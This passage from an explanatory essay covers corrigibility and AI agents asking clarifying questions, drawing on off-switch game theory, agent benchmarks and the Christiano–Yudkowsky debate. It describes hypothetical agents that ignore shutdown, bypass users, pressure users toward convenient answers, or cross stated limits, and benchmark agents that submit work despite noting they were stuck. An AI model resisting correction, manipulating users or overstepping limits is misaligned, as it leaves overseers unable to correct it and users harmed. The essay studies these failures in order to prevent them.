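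Neth also notes that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something, because evidence can mislead. Designers who make an agent more cautious could therefore weaken its reason to ask. Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to these decision rules, so the results describe the incentives of idealised agents and don't predict what a chatbot will do.

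### More rounds and private information

The original game lasts one round, and asking carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes both assumptions. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the user tells it to shut down. The agent concludes that the first action is bad, but if it stays on, it can propose the second. It therefore ignores the instruction and waits for the next round. Giving the user a third reply, "wait", solves this. A user who dislikes only the first proposal can say "wait", so the agent can now infer from "shut down" that it has nothing better to propose.

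Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise describe the literal robot in the block game as incorrigible, because its human had no move that would change its mind.

When asking a question is more trouble than the answer is worth, the agent will act without asking. It may still stop when the user tells it to, which seems an acceptable compromise for small tasks. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that the agents that failed its strict test mostly paused or waited, and were unlikely to carry out a plan the user had just rejected.

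A harder case arises when the agent knows something the user doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that has code for deleting some files. The code works on only one of two versions of the operating system. The user knows which version the computer has, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

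| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, a user with version 1 should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2 should agree. The pair then averages a payoff of 1. That rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the version 1 code without asking and asks only about the version 2 code. So an agent can have a reason to bypass the user even when it shares the user's goals and the user never errs.

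If the agent could say which code it has, the user would approve only the code that works, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, but they also show that partial communication sometimes gives the agent less reason to defer. This is a problem for an agent working in a folder with four thousand files, because it can't tell the user everything and has to choose what to mention.

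### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky goes further with the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

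*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a compatible result using machine learning models that infer a person's preferences from their choices. When the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the agent leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want, but asking questions is meant to reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose the folder agent is 99% sure that the user wants the reports deleted, and the user makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so the agent ignores the off switch. If 99% is the right figure, the user benefits on average. But if a bad prior has misled the agent and the real chance is only 30%, acting is worth −11 and waiting about 2, so the agent ignores the off switch when it most needs correction.

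An AI can ask sincere questions and still be impossible to correct about anything its prior rules out. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks which colour they like and uses the answer, but its prior rules out the possibility that people don't want the paperclips, so no answer can teach it that.

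Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the argument. Russell replied that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which requires its designers to have given every other possibility a probability of zero. He argued that if the prior excluded people's true wishes but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve without the AI. He added that staying switched on to gather evidence is itself an action, so the AI has a reason to ask first if staying on could do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, and there is nothing to worry about if it is certain to be harmless.

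Yudkowsky answered that the AI would stop deferring once it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. It can also foresee reaching that point, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown now. He doubts that anyone can currently write a learning rule that would end up close enough to human values. He argued that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people never need to correct, which is different from one that lets them correct it.

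The disagreement is mostly about whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will fix. Christiano's easy goal inference problem suggests that it can, since even a complete record of a person's behaviour doesn't show which of their actions were mistakes. This supports Yudkowsky's view that uncertainty can't replace a good prior and a good model of humans. Russell's argument is more convincing for systems that still have a lot to learn. The folder agent will probably never run out of evidence about its user, because the user gives it new tasks and can correct its mistakes.

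### An error in the code

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a system can refuse correction long before it has finished learning. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system scores the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty system rates the risky action higher whatever the human says, so it also ignores a shutdown instruction. In 5% of all cases, the system is faulty and the risky action loses 50 points. This is an average loss of 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

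This is consistent with the off-switch game theorem, which assumes that the system's prior and reward function are correct. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for the times when such assumptions fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

One possible safeguard is to let the human act first and check whether the system predicts their choices before it takes over, but Carey shows that this can fail too. Suppose a folder agent treats archiving and deleting as a single action, "clear", which it always carries out by deleting. It watches the user archive files for a month and predicts "clear" correctly every time, then takes over and deletes everything.

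Engineers could instead hard-code the system to obey the shutdown command. In Carey's example, the human can then ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it refuses. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't help, because a system that works properly will then shut down too.

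A subtler approach is to compensate the system for shutting down by giving it the reward it would otherwise have expected. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, discuss methods of this kind, which aim to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. In Carey's simple version, compensation works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's reward, but the system will still avoid the button if it gains even slightly by doing so, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

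Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, combined with a system that has no reason to remove it. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead proposes separate goals for deference, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The design ranks them so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Someone still has to define deference correctly, but that definition is probably easier to check than a prior over everything a person might want.

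### Steering the user towards an answer

An agent that has reason to ask questions can also have reason to influence the answers. Armstrong shows this in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* by extending Christiano's delivery example. Suppose the robot's goal is home delivery if the user says "home" and office delivery if the user says "office". This resembles Christiano's second repair because the goal is fixed and depends on future evidence, but the robot can change what the user says.

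Suppose the office is further away, so that delivering there is worth only 0.8 even when the user prefers it. The user prefers home with probability 0.6. If the robot asks a neutral question, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. It could also pressure the user until they say "home".

| How the robot defines its goal | Neutral question | Pressure to say "home" |
|---|---|---|
| What the user says | 0.92 | 1 |
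| What the user wanted beforehand | 0.92 | 0.6 |

Pressuring the user makes the task easier under the first definition, but under the second it makes the answer useless, and 40% of users get their item in the wrong place. Christiano replied in the same discussion that neither of his repairs has this problem, and that a design with it would look rather silly. He seems right about designs that treat an answer as evidence of a wish the user already had. The mistake may be easier to make when designers train a system to earn good ratings, because the user gives the rating afterwards and the system can affect it.

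The condition that prevents manipulation is that the values the system is learning must not depend on what it does. It isn't enough for the system's actions to leave its beliefs unchanged on average. Suppose the robot makes the user answer at random, with a 60% chance of saying "home". The robot's average belief is still 60%, and under the first definition it still expects a value of 0.92. But the answer is now unrelated to what the user wants, so the true average value of the delivery falls to 0.49.

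Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found that, besides manipulating the learning process, an agent that learns a reward function while optimising it may refuse to learn, or may choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering.

Defining the goal as what the user already wanted removes the agent's incentive to pressure the user, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from an answer given under pressure. If its model of humans assumes that people always say what they mean, it will conclude that someone who claims at gunpoint to be happy is happy. The model needs to account for how the agent's own behaviour affects what people say.

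The condition is also hard to meet because people's wishes change, and an assistant can change them. Neth notes that the assistant's proposal to book a hotel might alter what Alice wants. A designer could fix the goal at what the user wanted when they made the request. But if the folder agent then shows its user a forgotten draft and the user decides to finish it, the agent has to assume that the user wanted to keep it all along. That may be true if the user had only forgotten where the draft was, but it is less plausible if they had given up writing.

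## Checking whether a system asks when it should

One successful task doesn't show whether an agent understood the request. If the folder agent archives the old files and its user is happy, it may have worked out what this user wanted, or it may archive files for everyone. To tell which, a tester needs tasks where guessing usually fails, and must know the right answer in advance.

### Taking something out of a clear request

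The usual test starts with a task the agent can already do. The tester removes a piece of information and runs the agent again, first without letting it ask for that information and then letting it ask. If the agent couldn't do the original task, it would be hard to tell whether the missing information caused its later failures.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built 285 incomplete requests this way, from existing tests of office work, code repair and the use of software tools. A language model split each request into pieces concerning the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) or the context (such as who "the team" is). It rated how badly the agent would need each piece and how easily the agent could guess it, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each:

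priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In the folder request, the definition of "old" might rate 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, which makes it a good piece to remove. The list of files the program reads is just as critical, but the agent can look it up, so its priority is 0.

These ratings are only a model's estimates, so the researchers also ran agents on each shortened request. They called a request outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably filled the gap. They discarded requests that had turned into a different but sensible task. For example, if the tester deletes the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, it becomes a request for all users, which gives an agent no reason to ask for clarification.

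The benchmark deletes information entirely, but in a side experiment vague wording could be harder for agents to handle. They often made a confident wrong assumption about a phrase like "the file", but sometimes noticed missing information more easily. "Old files" is vague in the same way.

A language model with access to the full request played the user. It answered questions about the missing piece and told the agent to use its judgement about everything else. On the 100 tool-use requests, the results were:

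| Model | Success without asking | Success with asking | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

Success means that at least one of three attempts worked. The last column divides the gain in percentage points by the total number of questions. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions, or 15 for each extra task solved, while Sonnet 4.5 asked 186, or about six for each.

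On code repair, GPT-5.2 still asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11%, and its success rate did not improve. A model that asks readily in one kind of work may therefore rarely ask in another.

Gain per question can make a model that rarely asks look good. Gemini 3 Pro had the best figure on the office tasks, 0.24, because it asked in only 18% of attempts. It gained 4.8 points, while GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 with a figure of 0.04. It is more useful to know what the last few questions added. Pu and colleagues varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user and measured its partial progress on the tool-use tasks:

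| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on something else but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The 124 questions to the busy user added about 0.13 points each. Going from 124 questions to 186 added about 0.11 points per extra question, and going from 186 to 266 added only 0.03. A designer who knows roughly how much a question bothers the user can decide where to stop. The table also shows that a sentence or two in the prompt can halve the number of questions, so a model's result depends partly on its instructions.

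### Counting needless questions and missed ones

An agent could do well on many of these tests by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the agent's questions as well as its result. Each of the 300 coding and database tasks contains three to five blockers, which are gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. For example, the agent might be asked for the number of "quick" pit stops without being told what counts as quick.

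Agents find most of these blockers only after they have started work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, and 11% when it could read only the request. A test that counts only questions asked before work starts would miss most of the questions an agent asks.

The score combines two fractions:

- precision = questions about a real blocker / all questions;
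- recall = blockers the agent resolved by asking / all blockers;
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it instead asks one question and finds one of the five blockers, it has 100% precision and 20% recall, and its Ask-F1 is 33%.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, able to ask | Ask-F1 | Code, full information | Code, able to ask | Ask-F1 |
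|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

Success drops partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it has a 61% chance of catching each of four, it catches all of them in only 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, that gives it about a 36% chance of passing, close to Opus 4.6's 39.3%. Success would probably drop less on ordinary requests with a single gap. The low recall is more worrying, because no model found even 40% of the blockers in the coding tasks.

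By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, passing 27.7% of tasks across both kinds. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed about 20%, but Gemini's Ask-F1 was 43% and GLM's was 30%, so a tester who recorded only success would miss the difference in how well they asked. Gemini resolved more blockers, but GLM more often completed the task after getting answers.

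The models also failed in different ways. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. In 45% of the failures classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Getting better at noticing gaps would therefore help the GPT models more than Claude.

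Training can improve this. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real blocker, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Counting only the points for questions, asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of hitting a blocker is above 25%. Precision and recall improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with code.

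Every task in HiL-Bench leaves something out, so the benchmark can count irrelevant questions but can't show whether an agent refrains from asking when a request is already clear. It would also count "Shall I delete these 400 files?" as irrelevant unless the answer was on its list of blockers, although many users would want to be asked.

### The product around the model

People use a model through a harness, the software that gives it tools and standing instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks on commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code, which is when many of the blockers appear.

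The researchers then told the agents that they must ask questions and would fail if they didn't, and that they must not treat hints in the code as answers. Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and its pass rate was 53%, while Claude Code's reached only 12%. Claude Code responded better to being told not to infer answers than to being told to ask, and its highest pass rate with any instructions was 15%.

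A developer shouldn't copy these instructions unchanged into a product. Telling a model to ask can do little harm on tasks that always have gaps. But the folder's owner sometimes makes clear requests, and would probably get a needless question each time. The developer therefore needs to test the same model on clear requests too, with the instructions its users will have.

### When the answer arrives

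Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how long an answer stays useful. They took 84 of the LHAW requests and supplied the missing information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent would have asked. They reasoned that an answer loses value as the agent commits itself:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on the missing information)

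If half of what the folder agent has done depended on deleting rather than archiving, at most half the answer's original value remains. The success rates were:

| Task and missing information | Full request | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
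| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal helped very little if it came halfway through. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. In code repair, even a very late answer helped a lot, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written.

Gulati and colleagues' results mostly don't support the claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In code repair, late answers beat no answer for every kind of information. The clearest shortfall elsewhere, 25% with late answers against 33% with none, comes from only 28 combinations of model and task.

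They also observed 300 sessions of office tasks in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that none of them asked at the best time. This conclusion is uncertain for these tasks, because agents with the full request succeeded at most 29% of the time and early answers about the goal made no reliable difference.

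In the folder task, how far along the agent is matters less than what it has already done. It could spend 90% of its time listing files and still ask in time, but if its first action is to delete something permanently, asking 10% of the way through is too late.

### Asking, assuming and not noticing

Deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations, can fail without an obvious sign, because a report can look excellent while answering the wrong question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* by removing scope, technical terms and preferences from research questions. One question was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

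When the researchers removed all three kinds of detail, average scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. The share of cited documents that supported the report's claims didn't fall significantly, so checking citations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

They then sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing. The ranges cover three sets of questions:

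| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

These agents had little encouragement to ask. Their prompts didn't mention that a question might be incomplete, and asking meant stopping without a report. The low figures come from agents built to answer in one go, so they are weaker evidence of what the same models would do in a conversation.

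In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent had noticed no gap. This does not show that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and large gaps do more damage anyway. The score also covers only the first report, so it misses any later correction. A user who reads "I have assumed you mean adults" can correct it in one line, but an unstated assumption is much harder to correct.

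### Scoring doubt about the request separately

An agent should proceed carefully when it is unsure that its command will work, but ask when it is unsure what the user wants. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish these cases. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model report the two kinds of uncertainty separately at each step. Before choosing an action, the model rates the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and it must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more. It then rates its confidence in the action.

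The folder agent might be 95% confident that its delete command will run and still rate the request at 0.8, because "old" could mean several things. Reporting only the 95% would leave out the uncertainty about what the request means.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the tasks. He scored the decision to ask with F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that it asked on incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks where it asked. On the household tasks, the separate ratings raised average F1 by 73% compared with a single confidence score, and by 36% compared with a version that also kept a record of its earlier scores.

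These gains look smaller when compared with an agent that always asks. When half the tasks are incomplete, that agent has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The new method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks. F1 doesn't count the times an agent correctly stays silent, so accuracy is a fairer measure here. Always asking would be right half the time, while the new method was right about 68% of the time on the household tasks but only 49% on the shopping tasks, and GPT-5.1 asked on one in ten of the incomplete shopping requests.

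The extra ratings also lowered average task success from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that some agents spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear that they gave little thought to the action. The separate scores are worth recording, but a fixed threshold has the same drawback as in the example of the two folders, because it does not depend on what a mistake would destroy.

### Simulated users and real ones

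The simulated users in LHAW and HiL-Bench have the missing answer and never get tired of questions, even GPT-5.2's 480, so these tests show how well an agent does with a nearly ideal supervisor. A real user might stop reading after the fifth question, or not know the answer. But with a simulated user, the tester knows exactly what the user wanted.

Records of real use, by contrast, contain real requests but usually not the intent behind them. If the folder agent never asks and its user never interrupts, the agent may have understood the request, or the user may not have noticed the missing draft. An interruption is just as ambiguous, because the user may have spotted a mistake or changed their mind.

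Wen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers, who rewrote their questions until they were satisfied with the answer. Of 203 rewritten questions, 176 contained information missing from the first version. Among those 176, the first version lacked scope in 45% of cases, technical terms in 37% and preferences in 33%, and some lacked more than one of these.

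This is good evidence of what people leave out, although it comes from only three people. It doesn't show how often they leave things out, because the researchers shared only conversations in which the first answer disappointed them. Reading that answer may also have changed what they wanted. A tester can reduce this last problem by having people privately write down what they want before they type the request, then comparing the result with their note.

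### Misreading a request or ignoring a limit

An agent that oversteps a limit may not have known about it, or may have known and carried on anyway. Asking more clarifying questions won't fix the second problem. For example, a user might tell an agent to work only in one project folder and later find that it has changed files in another. The user had already stated the limit, so this looks more like failing to respect a limit than failing to guess one, although the agent may have misunderstood which files the limit covered.

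A tester can distinguish misunderstanding a limit from disregarding it by stating the limit plainly. Suppose the user tells the folder agent not to touch anything in the drafts folder, and the agent repeats this instruction before starting. The tester then fills the disk until deleting the drafts is the quickest way to finish. If the agent deletes them, it hasn't misread the request. If it leaves them alone but deleted them when nobody had mentioned the limit, the likely problem is how it infers unstated wishes. A bungled command can also cross a limit that the agent meant to respect, so the tester should check the log as well as the damage.

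### A short test for an agent

A tester can put the folder agent through a reasonable check using copies of real folders:

1. Collect requests the agent completes reliably when it has all the information, and write down the intended result of each.
2. Make several versions of each request. Leave one complete, remove a detail the agent can look up from another, and remove or blur a detail that only the user knows in a third.
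3. Run every version with the same harness and instructions that users will have, first without a way to ask and then with one.
4. Use a simulated user for most runs, but have it sometimes answer "I don't know" or lose patience. Repeat some of the runs with real people.
5. Record success, the number of questions, the share that were relevant, the gaps the agent missed, and whether it asked before its first permanent action.
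6. Add a few tasks with an explicit limit that is inconvenient to respect.

Thirty tasks are enough to find gross failures but not to compare two similar agents. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way for 30 tasks and 6 for 300. The most useful failure signs are:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Asks as often about complete requests as incomplete ones | It isn't detecting gaps |
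| Asks what it could have looked up | It asks before exploring |
| Asks good questions, but success doesn't rise | It doesn't use the answers |
| Notes in its reasoning that something is unclear, then carries on | It detects gaps but doesn't act on them |
| Asks only after deleting or sending something | It asks too late |
| Stops asking when the prompt calls the user busy, even before a permanent deletion | It gives too little weight to the stakes |
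| Repeats a limit correctly, then crosses it | It disregards limits it understands |

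## When no human can be consulted

Even an agent that knows exactly what to ask may be unable to consult anyone. The user may be out of reach for a few hours, as when the folder agent runs overnight. The user may be there but too slow to answer in time, as when the disk will be full in ten seconds. Or the designers may want the system to act on its own indefinitely, without a user.

An agent that expects to hear from its user in the morning can do the work that doesn't depend on the user's answers, as the robot did when it made Alice's pie crust before asking about the filling. This only works if leaving the rest alone is harmless. If a program writes data all night and will crash when the disk fills up, the agent has to free some space, and the user needs to have said beforehand which files it may delete. Any decision that must be made quickly also needs an answer prepared in advance. A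 system meant to run forever can't rely on either approach, because there will be no one to answer its questions later and people can't prepare answers to questions they haven't thought of.

### Tasks and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out orders and "sovereign" for one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why a genie might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.

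A task-directed system can query its user before and during a task. Its goals can also be finished with limited effort. "Clear this folder" is such a goal if the task ends once the folder is cleared, but not if the system keeps earning credit for making it tidier. Because the tasks are limited, designers can limit the system's powers too. Describing one task well enough to avoid disaster may be simpler than describing everything people value. A sovereign needs that fuller description in advance. If it were to look after the folder for fifty years, the description would have to cover how to weigh the user's privacy against their heirs' curiosity, and what to do with kinds of file that don't exist yet.

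But the system can only ask about an ambiguity it recognises, and Arbital describes the move from a sovereign to a genie as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Whoever gives a genie its orders also faces temptation for as long as it runs, whereas the builders of a sovereign face it mainly during development. Yudkowsky still advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, because he expects this to produce a more complete list of problems. They can then check designs for task-directed systems against that list.

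### Driving without sensors

Rohin Shah compares a full specification written in advance to a self-driving car driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, someone who could predict the weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car could work out each turn of the wheel before setting off. In practice, small errors build up. A heading that is off by a tenth of a degree takes a car a metre sideways in about 600 metres, which can be enough to put it out of its lane. A car with a camera can detect that it is drifting and steer back, so it doesn't need such good predictions.

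Control theory is the mathematics of such corrections. For many motion tasks, engineers can use it to prove that a controller with feedback will reach its goal safely even if an opponent disturbs it, provided there is a limit on how hard the opponent can push. Without feedback, whatever plan the engineers choose will typically fail under some disturbance within that limit.

In Shah's comparison, the wind stands for changes in people's values as new technologies and circumstances arrive, and the camera stands for fresh evidence about what people want. An AI that acts for centuries on what it has learned about people's current goals needs some source of this evidence, though nobody has to answer questions every few minutes to provide it. Shah applies this even to designs that consult simulated or idealised people, who must have experiences like the ones real people are having to give good feedback.

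Shah points out that the comparison fails because a driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles, but people may not know what they ultimately want. Their feedback can be wrong about the destination as well as the route, so someone also has to look after the process by which people find out what they want. Shah is less worried about questions too hard for people to answer. He thinks that by the time only those remain, the system has probably learned the simple things that prevent an existential catastrophe, and AI tools could help people with the rest.

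### Predicting the answer instead of asking

When the user is away, an agent can guess what the user would have said. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how far this can go in the discussion under the Arbital article.

Christiano starts with a genie that behaves safely when it consults a human, and converts it into what he calls a pseudo-genie. Whenever the original genie would consult the human, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the human's reply and acts on the prediction as if it were the real reply. Christiano claims that this system will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie fails catastrophically too. He also makes the stronger claim that, if the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He sets aside one exception, in which the AI predicts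 strange answers because it suspects it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human.

He wants the conversion because constant consultation becomes impractical. A genie needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, and the human may need advice from other AI systems, which need humans in turn. If each human decision requires advice from three AI systems, and each of those systems needs a human decision of its own, then after four levels one decision has required 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further human decisions.

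Christiano expects some predictions to be wrong but most of the errors to be harmless. A pseudo-genie is unlikely to predict that its user will give an order that would foreseeably get them killed, and avoiding that mistake takes no subtle understanding of human values. A classifier trained to spot instructions that a person might vigorously object to should catch most of them. Smaller errors lead the system to do things the user doesn't quite want for a while, which is regrettable but ordinary. He adds that something could go wrong if the system searched for plans that get past the classifier, which he thinks it should never do.

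Yudkowsky partly agrees. He thinks that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, and its builders knew this, they could probably convert it with much less work than it took to build. But he doubts that most genies worth building could make such predictions at the most critical moments. He would rather have a genie that can make a burrito with few side effects, and that reports any large effects for checking, than one that must predict what people would think of the long-term impact of AI-made burritos. What Arbital calls behaviorist genies couldn't make these predictions at all, because their designers would forbid them to model human minds in detail.

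His best example involves ten barrels that a human can see into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red", which is a sensible guess from its data but an absurd mistake to the human. The barrels represent parts of human judgement that earlier answers don't determine, such as a reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer. A system without that reluctance might reflect forever without seeing a reason to acquire it, so people have to supply it.

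Suppose the folder agent has asked about nine old folders and heard "delete" each time. A simple rule, which adds one imaginary answer of each kind to the record, gives a probability of 10/11, or 91%, that the user will say "delete" again. As before, deleting is worth 10 if the user wants it and −40 if not, while leaving the files is worth 0 if the user wants them deleted and 10 if not. On average, deleting is then worth about 5.5 and leaving the files 0.9, while acting on a perfect answer is worth 10, so the agent should ask if it can. If it can't, and simply maximises its expected score, it will delete the tenth folder even if that folder holds the only scans of a grandmother's letters.

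Yudkowsky also worries about small errors that add up. Suppose the user would raise an important objection in one round out of 100. The most likely reply in each round doesn't include it, so an agent that always predicts the most likely reply will never predict the objection. A real user would raise it at least once in 100 rounds with probability 63%, if the rounds are independent. The agent could instead sample replies in proportion to their probabilities. The objection would then come up about as often as it should, though not necessarily in the round where it mattered. A real user may also answer differently from a predicted one because the real user never had the 99 earlier exchanges that the agent simulated.

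The accumulation is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent acts on 1,000 predicted answers, gets 1% of them wrong, and does irreversible harm in 1% of those cases. Each decision then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of irreversible harm, and the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the agent asks a human in the cases that hold 80% of the errors, and the human answers correctly, the chance falls to about 2%. Over longer runs, both figures rise:

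| Decisions | Chance of irreversible harm without asking | Chance if the agent asks where 80% of the errors are |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 18% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 86% |

If its error rate stays the same, an agent that never stops will almost certainly do irreversible harm eventually, whether or not it asks questions. It needs an error rate that falls as it learns and a way to identify which decisions are likely to be wrong. If 80% of the errors in every 1,000 decisions are among its 50 least certain predictions, it can catch that 80% by asking 50 questions. If the errors are spread evenly, catching the same share takes 800.

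This makes the random consultation in Christiano's pseudo-genie look inefficient, because an agent that asks about a random 5% of its decisions catches only about 5% of its errors. His general point seems right for everyday decisions, and language models have strengthened it by predicting ordinary human judgements well. They help less with the barrels, where the relevant fact isn't in the data. Christiano regards the conversion as only about one step in ten of his approach, and he thinks the two men differ more in their research methods than in their optimism.

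### Learning to need a mentor less

An agent can learn to make fewer errors, but trial and error is dangerous when some errors are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. One earns a point every round, and the other leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns nothing forever. In a second world that looks identical, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Without further knowledge, no algorithm can do well in both worlds. Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming there are no traps or by returning the agent to the start after each attempt.

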